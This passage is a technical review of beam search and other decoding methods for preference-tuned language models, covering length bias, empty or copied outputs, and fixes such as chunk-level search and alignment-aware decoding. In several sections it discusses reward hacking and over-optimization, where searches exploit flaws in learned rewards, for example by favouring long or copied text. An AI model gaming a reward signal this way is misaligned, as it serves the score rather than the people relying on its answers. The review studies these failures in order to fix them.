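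The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) gives an example from English to German. Greedy decoding produced a sentence about a woman's husband, a former Tory councillor. A wide beam found a more probable sentence that stopped before mentioning his party.

If a model scores an early ending too highly, beam search prefers it to any longer translation whose total log-probability falls below it. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* gives the example of a sentence about British rowers winning Olympic gold. The empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1, and the correct translation had fallen below that by the third step. A narrow beam avoided this error only because the end-of-sequence token ranked 622nd at the first step, so the search discarded the empty translation immediately.

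The same paper compares two ways of ranking Russian-to-English translations. The length ratio is the length of the output divided by the length of the human translation.

| Beam width | BLEU, ranked by total | Length ratio | BLEU, ranked by average per token | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 | 26.2 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 23.3 | 0.84 | 26.3 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.31 | 25.3 | 1.02 |

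With 1,000 beams and no correction, 37% of the translations were empty. Length normalization removed most, but not all, of the damage. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017) also describes a "sweet spot" for beam width and notes earlier evidence that very large beams do worse even with a length penalty.

Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, measured the decline in translation, summarization and captioning, all without preference tuning. They scored translations and captions with BLEU and summaries with ROUGE-1, a similar measure.

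| Task | 1 beam | 3 | 5 | 25 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 25.3 | 26.0 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 23.1 | 21.4 |
| News summaries | 33.6 | 34.2 | 34.2 | 34.0 | 33.7 | 33.2 |
| Image captions | 29.7 | 32.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 29.8 |

The summary scores rise and then fall, as in the DPO experiment, but they vary by only one point. Rafailov and colleagues saw a fall large enough to show in a test on 256 posts, so the ordinary decline may be too small to explain theirs.

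### What the most probable answer looks like

A beam search can miss the most probable answer, so a bad result might come from the search or from the model. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, separated the two with an algorithm that always finds the most probable translation. It runs an ordinary beam search and records the log-probability of the best translation found. It then explores the tree of possible translations one branch at a time, abandoning a branch once its log-probability falls below that of the best complete translation so far. Extending a branch can never raise its log-probability, so this never discards the most probable translation.

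On 2,169 English sentences, beam search with a width of 10 missed the most probable German translation 58% of the time, and a width of 100 still missed it 54% of the time. Yet beam search scored 30.3 BLEU, while exact search, which always finds the most probable translation, scored 2.1. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and almost always empty for sentences of more than 40 tokens. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, exact search returned many that were only slightly longer than the minimum.

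Larger language models have the same fault. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, ran exact search on three models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 prompts. The most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA, which had no fine-tuning, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of LLaMA fine-tuned on instructions or conversations with full answers, which probably taught them not to stop immediately.

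Fine-tuning did not remove the other faults. For 46 prompts, Alpaca's most probable answer was a placeholder that meant "no output". Guanaco's most probable answer was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt. LLaMA gave non-empty answers mostly to factual questions with a single right answer, while Alpaca and Guanaco gave empty answers mostly to open-ended prompts.

Neither Alpaca nor Guanaco had preference tuning, so they are closer to a DPO model's reference model than to the DPO model itself. The more recent tests from earlier sections are mixed. Five beams badly hurt Zhang and colleagues' largest supervised model, while 64 beams helped Joo and Klabjan's models. On Shi and colleagues' news summaries, beam search hurt the untuned Llama model but not its chat version. Beam search failures without preference tuning are therefore well documented.

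### Why the most probable answer can be a bad one

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that a translation model's most probable output, its mode, represents the model's distribution poorly because the probability is spread over a vast number of translations. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. On sentences like those in the training data, the samples covered between 16% and 58% of the total probability on average, depending on the direction of translation. On test sentences from other sources, they covered less than 10%, and less than 1% for Sinhala and Nepali.

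In every translation direction, the beam search translation was also missing from the 1,000 samples for more than half of the test sentences. The samples were about as long as human translations, while the beam search translations were usually shorter. When the empty translation appeared at all, it appeared about once in 1,000 samples. An empty translation can therefore be a model's most likely output and still almost never be sampled. But the average sample scored worse than the beam search translation, so these results count against exact search more than against narrow beams.

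In *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), Yoshida and colleagues accept that the mode is a poor summary, and argue that it can be bad even in a perfect model if the training data contain a little noise. Suppose a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, and a small fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract then has probability $(1-\epsilon)/2^{100}$ and each bad text has probability $\epsilon/10$, so the bad texts become the most probable once $\epsilon$ exceeds about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is bad, exact search always produces a bad text, although sampling produces one only about once in a trillion answers.

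Errors that vary a lot have the opposite effect. Take a perfect model of 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of a spelling mistake. A sample contains ten mistakes on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives $10^{-100}$, which is the chance that every word is wrong.) But the mode, the single most likely story, has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Together, these two effects could produce a best beam width without any learned reward, because a narrow beam would avoid scattered mistakes and a wide one would also find the rare bad text that is always the same.

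A copy of the input is one such text. *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports that an English-to-French system copied the source sentence in 2.6% of outputs with a beam width of 1 and 3.5% with a width of 20. The first copied word has a low probability, so only a wide beam keeps it. Each later word has a high probability, so the copy soon scores higher than the real translations.

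Cohen and Beck found a more general version of this. They looked at steps where beam search departed from the most probable token and measured how much less probable the chosen token was. With five beams, 386 English-to-German translations began with a departure, of which 200 scored better than the greedy translation and 169 scored worse. Wider beams made more early departures, and the added ones mostly made the translation worse. The harmful departures also involved much less probable tokens. The typical bad translation had an unlikely opening followed by predictable text.

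Correcting for length doesn't remove this problem. Eikema and Aziz cite a 2020 experiment in which people rated open-ended texts of the same length. The ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell.

Exact preference tuning should suppress such texts. Suppose that the reference model gives an empty summary a probability of one in a billion and a good summary one in a trillion, which is typical for 30 tokens. The empty summary is then ahead by $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ in log-probability. The tuned model adds each answer's reward divided by $\beta$, so the good summary becomes more probable if its reward is higher by 3.5 at $\beta = 0.5$, or by 0.7 at $\beta = 0.1$. A difference of 3.5 means that people would choose the good summary 97% of the time, as they surely would against a blank. But the comparisons were between ordinary summaries, so the learned reward for a blank or a copied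 post depends on how the network generalizes. The search could then fail because of a fault in the reference model that preference tuning had no data to correct.

### Why a plain likelihood search should shorten answers

Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, tested whether the bias toward short text is specific to translation. They trained German-to-English and Chinese-to-English systems on source sentences cut to various percentages of their length, from 100% down to 0%. A system that sees only the first tenth of a sentence has to invent the rest, so the task resembles open-ended writing. They ranked outputs by total log-probability without normalization.

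Wider beams gave shorter output, especially when the systems received less of the source. Only greedy decoding had the opposite problem, producing output much longer than the human translations when the source was short. Repeated phrases were more common in more open-ended tasks, but wider beams reduced them, probably because short sentences leave less room for repetition. Random samples had neither the length problems nor the repetition. Riley and Chiang also cite a 2020 study by Ari Holtzman and colleagues, known for its examples of repetitive text, in which story generation stopped immediately at widths of 64 or more.

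So, judging by how plain likelihood search works on a model without preference tuning, the summaries in the Reddit experiment should have become shorter. Either the experiment didn't rank summaries by total log-probability, or the models gave long text unusually high probabilities.

### The ranking rule can reverse the choice

Suppose that a search has finished two answers:

| Answer | Tokens | Average log-probability per token | Total log-probability |
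|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20 | −0.5 | −10 |
| Long | 100 | −0.3 | −30 |

The 20-token answer has the higher total log-probability, −10 against −30, but the 100-token answer has the higher average, −0.3 against −0.5. The long answer's 80 extra tokens raise its average because their own average log-probability is −0.25, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.78. Extra text raises the average whenever its tokens are more predictable than the answer's average so far. If the score divides the total by the length raised to a power $\alpha$, the long answer wins when $5^\alpha > 3$, or $\alpha$ above about 0.68.

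Yoshida and colleagues give a real example, a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand. The system's most probable translation was empty, with a log-probability of −7.9. The best four-token translation, "Four people died", had −9.2, and the best twelve-token translation, which also mentioned the tourist zone, had −9.6. Ranking by total log-probability therefore selects the empty translation, while ranking by the average per token selects the twelve-token one, which averages −0.8 against −2.3 for the four-token one.

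### Length normalization

In Hugging Face Transformers, which the public DPO code uses, the length penalty is the exponent $\alpha$. The default of 1 divides the total score by length, and ranking by the total requires setting it to 0. The translation toolkit fairseq has the same default. The one-line code change that Rafailov and colleagues describe is consistent with keeping the default, though they don't state the setting.

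The partial answers on a beam all have the same length, so normalization has no effect on which of them survive. It affects how finished answers are ranked and, in some software, when the search stops. A wider beam finishes more answers, usually of more varied lengths, and with normalization the top-ranked answer can be a long one that a narrow beam would not have finished.

Evidence from translation supports the direction of this effect but not its size. In the Russian-to-English table, normalized output grew by only about 6% between 10 and 1,000 beams. Stahlberg and Byrne found that exact search with normalization gave translations 3% longer than the human ones. However, their search covered only a limited range of lengths, for example up to 1.2 times the source, so it could not have returned a far longer translation.

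Length normalization also depends on the software version, because older versions of Transformers counted the prompt as part of the length for models like Pythia. With a 400-token post, the two answers in the example would score −10/420 ≈ −0.024 and −30/500 = −0.060, so the short one would win again. If the experiment ran on such a version, normalization would explain much less of the growth in answer length. Kasai and colleagues found that summarization quality differed greatly between variants of beam search, so an unstated setting is a gap in the evidence.

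### Text that is almost certain

Length normalization is much riskier when the model can copy or repeat text. Suppose that the 20-token answer, with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, could continue by copying the post. The first copied token has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each later one has a probability of 0.98. After about 14 copied tokens, the average rises above −0.5. After 480, it is about −0.05, because the 6.9 lost on the first copied token is spread over the whole text. The total is then about −26.5, compared with −10 for the short answer, so ranking by total would still strongly favor the short answer.

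The syringe summary from 20 beams, which copied the post after an unexpected "A:", fits this closely. A search with five beams would probably have discarded the unlikely "A:", just as narrow beams discard the first copied word in translation.

This is a single case, and no one has reported how many of the 256 summaries contained copied or looping text. A length bonus learned from the preference data, discussed in the section on reward hacking, could also give copied text the highest score, even without normalization.

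### A reluctance to stop

DPO may also have made the end-of-sequence token less probable. Park and colleagues showed that DPO models write longer answers even with ordinary sampling, which involves neither beam width nor normalization. In their dialogue task, the answers were almost twice as long as the reference model's within the first tenth of a pass through the training data. Sampled answers can get longer only if the model becomes less likely to end them along the way, so this is good evidence of some drop in the end token's probability. But Park and colleagues did not report that probability or use beam search.

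A slightly lower probability of ending the answer has little effect on a plain likelihood search. If the chance of ending were the same after every token, doubling the average length would mean halving that chance, which lowers the log-probability of ending by 0.69. Ten more tokens of ordinary prose, with a typical probability of 0.4 each, would lower the answer's log-probability by 9.2, so the search would still favor stopping.

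Reluctance to end also doesn't explain, by itself, why DPO summaries grow as the beam widens, though it would explain why they are long at every width. If the end token ranks tenth at the point where a summary is complete, five beams will discard that ending and 20 beams will keep it. Wider beams should then find more early endings, as they did in translation, and the summaries should get shorter.

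A lower probability of ending could make longer answers score higher when the added text is nearly certain. Suppose that DPO has cut the probability of ending a complete summary from 0.5 to 0.01. Ending there now lowers the total log-probability by 4.6. If the model instead starts copying, with a probability of 0.1, continues for 100 tokens with a probability of 0.995 each, and then ends with a probability of 0.5, the total falls by only about 3.5. The longer text therefore scores higher even without length normalization. At the old probability of 0.5, ending immediately would lower the total by only 0.7, so the shorter text would score higher. Text that reaches the length limit may avoid the reduction for ending altogether, since some software returns it without an end token.

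The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones in the Reddit models. The combination is plausible because the fine-tuned reference model learned from summaries that all ended after 24 to 48 tokens, so it probably gives the end token a high probability after a complete summary.

### A rerun with the missing controls

Two additions to the original experiment would separate these causes. The first is to run the reference model on the same posts and at the same beam widths as the DPO model. The second is to rank the finished summaries both by total log-probability and by average log-probability per token. Both rankings can come from a single search if the program saves every finished candidate and its stopping rule doesn't depend on the normalized score.

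| Where summaries grow with beam width | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Both models, only when ranked by the average | Length normalization, with no need for preference tuning |
| DPO model only, only when ranked by the average | Normalization, acting on probabilities that DPO has changed |
| DPO model only, under both rankings | Reluctance to stop or a learned length bonus, probably with near-certain text |
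| Both models, under both rankings | Near-certain text that the DPO model inherited from the reference model |

The program should also record the end token's probability at each position and separately count the summaries that hit the length limit or copy the post.

If the growth in length disappears when the search ranks candidates by total score instead of normalized score, Rafailov and colleagues' explanation loses much of its support. The long summaries would then come from the normalization, and their length would no longer suggest that the search had exploited the learned reward.

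## Which changes to the search keep the gain?

If length normalization makes the summaries longer, the simplest fix is to rank finished summaries by total log-probability. Nobody appears to have tested this on a DPO model's summaries. Researchers have tested more elaborate fixes, mostly on other tasks, and only a few of those tests varied the beam width.

### Searching among sampled text

Ordinary beam search considers every token in the vocabulary at each step, so a wide beam can keep openings that the model would almost never write. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by drawing the candidates as samples. Their method, chunk-level beam search, uses a large model to write the text and two small models to score it. One small model has had DPO training, and the other is its reference model. The large model needs no further training. The search works as follows:

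1. Start with $W$ copies of the prompt.
2. For each unfinished answer, sample $K$ continuations of $L$ tokens from the large model. This gives up to $WK$ candidates.
3. Score each candidate by its total log ratio under the two small models, counted from the start of the answer.
4. Keep the $W$ candidates with the highest scores.
5. Repeat from step 2 until all $W$ answers are finished, then return the one with the highest log ratio.

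The log ratio can rank unfinished answers because, for an exactly tuned pair, it equals the rise in $V^*$ since the prompt, divided by $\beta$. With $W = 1$ and chunks of unlimited length, the method is best-of-$n$ sampling. With one-token chunks and every possible token as a candidate, it is ordinary beam search on the log ratio.

Sampling makes strange openings rare. If a token that starts a copied passage has a probability of 1 in 1,000, 16 samples include it at a given position only 1.6% of the time. Sampling therefore helps with searches that stray outside the training data and with unlikely openings followed by predictable text. It does not remove a length bonus that the small models have learned.

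Zhou and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the human comparisons, used it to relabel the pairs, and tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on the new labels with DPO. The tuned GPT-2 and its reference model guided four larger models, from GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) to Llama-3-8B, with $W = 4$, $K = 4$ and $L = 5$.

On 1,000 test posts, the guided summaries scored well above those from best-of-16 sampling with the same log ratio, and nearly as high as those from large models tuned directly with DPO. Three of the four large models already summarized better than the small tuned model, and its guidance still improved them. However, the same reward model labeled the training data and scored the summaries, so the test could not reveal flaws in that model, such as a preference for length.

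With 16 candidates per step, keeping eight partial answers with two continuations each gave the best summaries. Keeping eight of 16 candidates also selects less strongly than keeping four, so this result doesn't show that the method tolerates wide beams. Chunks of intermediate length worked best.

Zhou and colleagues guided chat models on AlpacaEval 2.0 with two public pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. The best-of-$n$ column uses the Zephyr pair's log ratio and the same number of samples.

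| Large model | Sampling | Best-of-$n$ | Chunk search, Zephyr pair | Chunk search, Tulu pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 10.1% | 13.1% | 13.7% | 13.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 16.2% | 17.6% | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9% | 25.4% | 27.2% | 26.0% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4% | 36.6% | 37.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 16.0% | 19.6% | 20.1% | 19.8% |

The rise from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two measurements are independent, but all five models improved with both pairs. Plain beam search had not helped the four Llama models. With the Zephyr pair, choosing among complete answers accounted for at least about half of the gain in every row, so pruning unfinished answers added little.

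The method did less well at writing positive movie reviews. On that task, emulated fine-tuning (EFT) did better than the method at EFT's best setting. EFT adds a multiple of the small models' log ratio to the large model's log-probabilities at every token. Zhou and colleagues also warn that more candidates and shorter chunks can lead to over-optimization.

### Ranking finished solutions

A DPO model can also rank answers that another model has finished writing. Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) did this for math and programming problems in *V-STaR*. In each of three rounds, a generator model wrote 16 solutions per training problem, and a program checked the final answers or ran tests on the code. The researchers added the correct solutions to the generator's training data. They used DPO to train a second model, the verifier, on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. At test time,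 the generator wrote 128 solutions per problem and the verifier ranked them.

The verifier ranks solutions by its own probability rather than by the log ratio, so its ranking includes the reference model's preferences, as likelihood search does. But it only compares solutions that the generator wrote, and its training pairs came from earlier versions of the same generator. It therefore rarely has to score unfamiliar text, whereas the summarization models were trained on a fixed set of summaries, with no comparisons of their own outputs.

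Hosseini and colleagues also devised a cheap way to measure how accuracy changes with the number of candidates. Sort $N$ solutions by the verifier's score, counting places from zero. Among $k$ solutions drawn at random, the one in place $i$ has the top score with probability

$$p_i = \frac{k}{N} \prod_{j=1}^{k-1} \frac{N-i-j}{N-j}$$

The accuracy of the top choice is the sum of $p_i$ over the correct solutions. One set of 128 solutions is therefore enough to compute the accuracy for every $k$ and detect any decline. This shortcut doesn't work for beam search, because each width produces different text.

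When choosing among 64 solutions, V-STaR was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than earlier methods in math and 4 to 12 points more accurate in programming. Part of this gain came from the better generator. The DPO verifier also outperformed the usual kind, which learns to classify each solution as right or wrong. Summaries can't be automatically checked in this way, so the same approach would need people or a reward model to supply the comparisons.

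### Searching on the log ratio

The worked tree showed that the tuned model can prefer a worse answer because the reference model favors it. Alignment-aware decoding, which Berdoz and colleagues proposed in 2026, removes this preference by choosing each token by its log ratio. It first discards implausible tokens. A token $v$ stays in the running only if

$$\pi(v \mid s) \ge \alpha \max_{v'} \pi(v' \mid s)$$

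where $\pi$ is the DPO model and $\alpha$ is usually 0.1. Among the remaining tokens, the method picks the one with the highest $\log \pi(v \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)$.

Suppose the tuned model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.01, and the reference model gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.001. Their log ratios are −0.18, 0.41 and 2.30. Greedy decoding picks the first token, and a search on the log ratio alone picks the third. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is 0.05, which removes the third token, so alignment-aware decoding picks the second.

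The filter is essential because a token's log ratio cannot exceed $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$. A token with a reference probability of 0.98 can score at most 0.02, while one at 0.001 can score up to 6.9. Without the filter, the search would favor rare tokens over the ordinary words that grammar requires. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the most probable token is the only candidate whenever its probability is above 0.91.

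The filter would usually block the first token of a copied passage, but it would not stop copying that had already begun, because each copied token is then nearly certain and so is the only candidate the filter leaves.

The table shows average scores from separate reward models for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers on three preference datasets. "Light" tuning trained only the small set of added weights described earlier, and "full" tuning trained all the weights.

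| Dataset and tuning | Greedy | Best of 2 | EFT | Alignment-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, light | 8.45 | 9.04 | 10.03 | 13.71 |
| Skywork, full | 11.50 | 11.71 | 12.12 | 13.40 |
| Nectar, light | 1.45 | 2.15 | 2.28 | 3.63 |
| Nectar, full | 2.46 | 2.90 | 3.35 | 3.45 |
| Anthropic dialogue, light | −1.83 | −1.65 | −1.74 | −0.97 |
| Anthropic dialogue, full | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.29 |

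The new method scored highest in every lightly tuned case. With full tuning, its lead shrank, and EFT beat it on Anthropic's dialogue data. Berdoz and colleagues explain that fuller training moves more of the preference signal into the model's own probabilities, which leaves less for the log ratio to add. Consistent with this, full tuning on Skywork raised the greedy score by 3 points but barely changed the alignment-aware score.

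The reference model also matters. When Berdoz and colleagues replaced it with a small general-purpose Llama model, the score of their 8-billion-parameter model on Skywork fell from 19.3 to 13.1, slightly below greedy decoding.

Results from language model judges mostly matched those from the reward models. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the alignment-aware answers to greedy ones in 71.5% of comparisons for OLMo-2-7B, an open model tuned with DPO, and in 75.2% for the 13-billion-parameter version. For the smallest model, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen tuned on Nectar, the win rate was only 44%. The paper doesn't mention correcting these comparisons for length, and in its examples alignment-aware decoding tends to produce fuller answers. When the prompt was to assign a thermostat to a store department, greedy decoding produced "Smart Home", while alignment-aware decoding gave the same answer in a sentence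 that explained why.

Forty human raters made 502 comparisons of answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model tuned on Skywork. They preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy decoding 58.7% of the time, which is about two standard errors above 50% if the comparisons were spread evenly over the four baselines. They preferred it more often over EFT (70.8%), the reference model (71.7%) and best-of-2 sampling (73.5%).

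The raters liked best-of-2 least, although the reward model had ranked it above greedy decoding of the tuned model. This disagreement is a reason to trust the reward scores less, including those that show that beam width has little effect.

### More beams on the log ratio

Alignment-aware decoding keeps only one partial answer. When Berdoz and colleagues added beams to the search on the log ratio, scores fell quickly, even with a strict filter of $\alpha = 0.7$. They compare this drop to over-optimization at decoding time.

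To fix this, at each step they measure the entropy of the tokens that pass the filter, which is low when the next token is nearly certain. If the entropy is below a threshold, they replace the reference model's probabilities with equal ones, so the DPO model's probabilities rank the tokens at that step. With this threshold, quality no longer collapsed and wider beams improved the scores.

Since the threshold restores likelihood scoring wherever the text is predictable, the result supports the idea that likelihood protects a search from errors in the log ratio. But the test used only one model and one dataset, and the answers were chat responses rather than summaries.

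### Models tuned with PPO

The log ratio is a less reliable guide for models trained by other methods. Berdoz and colleagues trained Llama models with PPO for 20,000 episodes and then compared the same decoding methods:

| Dataset | Greedy | Best of 2 | EFT | Alignment-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argilla | 2.09 | 2.51 | 3.33 | 4.46 |
| Nectar | 1.79 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 2.68 |
| Skywork | 7.22 | 10.40 | 3.48 | 3.02 |

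On Skywork, the new method scored less than half as much as greedy decoding. Berdoz and colleagues attribute the mixed results to PPO, which optimizes against a separate reward model and does not preserve the gap between the tuned and reference models that their method uses. Chunk-level search improved results for the Llama 2 chat models even though Meta had tuned them with PPO. It scored text with a separate pair of DPO and reference models, so it didn't depend on how PPO had changed the model that wrote the text.

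### Selecting less hard

If errors in the score cause the decline, the search can stop before it reaches the answers with the largest errors. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging and apply it to best-of-$n$ sampling. A "soft" version of best-of-$n$ chooses candidate $i$ at random with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

where $r_i$ is its score. At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-$n$.

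Another proposed method, Best-of-Poisson, draws the number of candidates at random, as 1 plus a Poisson variable, and returns the highest-scoring one. If scores are uniformly distributed, this is almost the same as sampling from the exact optimum of the tuning objective. For the same average score, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 0.007 higher than the optimum's.

The HedgeTune algorithm finds how strongly to optimize for the score, using a sample of answers that have both a score and a trusted measure of quality. It replaces each score with its percentile $u$, between 0 and 1. The percentile of the candidate chosen by best-of-$n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the best $n$ is where the average quality under this density stops rising as $n$ grows.

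Suppose that quality is $u - u^{16}$, which rises until about the 83rd percentile and then falls to zero. The average quality of the top-ranked answer among $n$ candidates is then $n/(n+1) - n/(n+16)$. This is 0.44 for a single answer, peaks at 0.60 with four candidates, and falls to 0.44 with 16 and 0.13 with 100.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and altered the rewards so that higher scores meant lower quality among the top-scoring ones. Even when this affected only the top 5%, soft selection with a tuned $\lambda$ gave about 10% more reward than ordinary best-of-$n$ with about 50 or more candidates. In their experiment with small proxy reward models, described earlier, tuning either $n$ or $\lambda$ recovered the peak. When a reward model was wrong from the start, the best setting was $\lambda = 0$, which ignores the reward.

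HedgeTune needs trusted scores once, for calibration. One could choose a beam width the same way, by comparing several widths on held-out posts. But the proof that quality has at most one peak doesn't cover beam search, so one would have to test each width.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give theoretical support for this kind of tuning. They measure a reward model's error by how often it misorders two typical answers, and success by win rate. They prove that, under these measures, best-of-$n$ with the right $n$ is optimal among methods that only sample answers and score them.

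They also propose a variant whose results cannot get worse as $n$ grows. It penalizes giving an answer much more probability than the reference model does. For example, under a hard limit of ten times the reference probability, the most aggressive policy possible chooses at random among the top-scoring tenth of answers. Drawing more candidates would only locate that tenth more precisely.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers

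Hedging treats all high scores with the same suspicion. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower only the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network $P$ to predict the hidden state $T$ that the reward model computes for an answer, using ordinary answers from the language model. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answers and badly for others. The corrected score is

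$$\hat r(x,y) - \lambda\, \lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y) \rVert^2$$

The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with up to 512 candidates per question. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy at the best number of candidates, then at 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
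| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The prediction network was trained only on grade-school math. On the two harder tests, choosing the most typical answer without the reward model worked best. Using the reward model made the results worse, and the combined score reduced this harm but did not remove it.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number after a special marker. In one example, a long, wrong solution without the marker got the reward model's highest score among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th.

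The networks that predicted the hidden state most accurately gave lower final accuracy when used as filters, because they also predicted it well for unusual answers. Replacing the reward model's hidden state with the output of a random network worked much worse.

This kind of penalty might suit the Reddit summaries, though nobody has tried it there. A copied post is highly probable under the reference model, so a likelihood penalty barely lowers its score, but the post's hidden state may be very different from that of an ordinary summary.

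Disagreement between several tuned models is another possible sign of error. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes a method that draws answers and rejects those to which any model in an ensemble gives a low probability. In practice it rejects so many that generation becomes slow. An alternative rule scores an answer by its average probability across the models minus $\eta$ times the standard deviation. For two models, the theoretical guarantee requires $\eta = 1$. If they give an answer probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01, its score is then 0.01, the lower of the two. The researchers found that $\eta = 0.1$ worked better, which gives 0.019, close to the plain average of 0.02. An ensemble can catch errors peculiar to one model, but not a bias that all the models learned from the same comparisons.

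### Changing the training

Training can also remove the cause before any search begins. The length penalty that Park and colleagues added to DPO changes the optimal policy to

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \alpha |y|)/\beta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the penalty per token, not the filter in the previous method. The penalty becomes part of the model's probabilities, so likelihood search should take it into account without any change to the decoder. Park and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.05$ for one set of models on the Reddit summaries. At $\beta = 0.1$, this lowers an answer's log-probability by 0.5 per token, while the length bonus estimated earlier would add 0.15 per token. Copying 100 tokens of the post would then lower the log-probability by 50, enough to rule out almost any such summary.

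The penalized models' summaries were still slightly longer on average than the reference model's. A penalty more than three times the estimated bonus should have shortened them, so either the bonus is larger for text the model writes itself or the penalty doesn't fully carry over to such text. The summaries in the training pairs average fewer than 40 tokens, and nobody has tested whether a penalty learned from them works on a 500-token copy.

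The penalty also didn't raise the win rate on summaries at a given $\beta$. The rate fell slightly, but within the margin of error. The penalty does better at equal average length because it allows a small $\beta$ without long answers. Park and colleagues generated all of these summaries by sampling, so they did not test whether the penalty helps a wide beam.

Fisch and colleagues, who proposed reward distillation, also tested it only on sampled answers, not with beam search. Their method trains the model toward a separate reward model's scores. Two other training remedies have direct evidence from beam search, though neither started from a DPO model. The calibration method of Zhao, Khalman and colleagues let summaries keep improving with wider beams, and Supervised Optimism Correction fixed beam search with a beam of five on math problems.

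Berdoz and colleagues used decoding to improve training. They ran DPO again on pairs that had alignment-aware answers as preferred and ordinary samples from the DPO model as rejected. On UltraFeedback, greedy answers from the retrained models beat those of the original in 58% to 62% of comparisons. A second round undid the gain. The new model's greedy answers won only half of the comparisons on UltraFeedback and 38% on Argilla. Repeated retraining thus also led to over-optimization.

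### Computing costs

The remedies differ greatly in cost. The table counts the text that the system writes for each answer it returns.

| Method | Answers written in parallel | Other models needed |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search with five beams | 5 | None |
| Alignment-aware decoding | 1 | Reference model, at every token |
| Chunk-level search, 70-billion-parameter models | 4 | Two 7-billion-parameter models |
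| Chunk-level search, Reddit summaries | 16 | Two GPT-2 models |
| V-STaR | 64 | Verifier |
| Best-of-$n$ with the familiarity penalty | Up to 512 | Reward model and prediction network |

Alignment-aware decoding ran at about half the speed of greedy decoding on one GPU and three quarters of its speed on two. On Argilla and Nectar, best-of-$n$ sampling with 50 samples did not match alignment-aware decoding, even when the same reward model chose the sample and judged the result. On Skywork, four samples were enough to match it.

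In chunk-level search, the large model uses most of the compute. Judging by parameter counts, two 7-billion-parameter scorers add about 20% to the compute needed to run a 70-billion-parameter model, bringing the whole search to nearly five times the compute of one sample. Short chunks become expensive when the large model is available only through a commercial interface that has to reread the whole text for each new chunk. Zhou and colleagues therefore used 100-token chunks for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. A chunk that long would cover an entire Reddit summary, so the search would only choose among finished answers.
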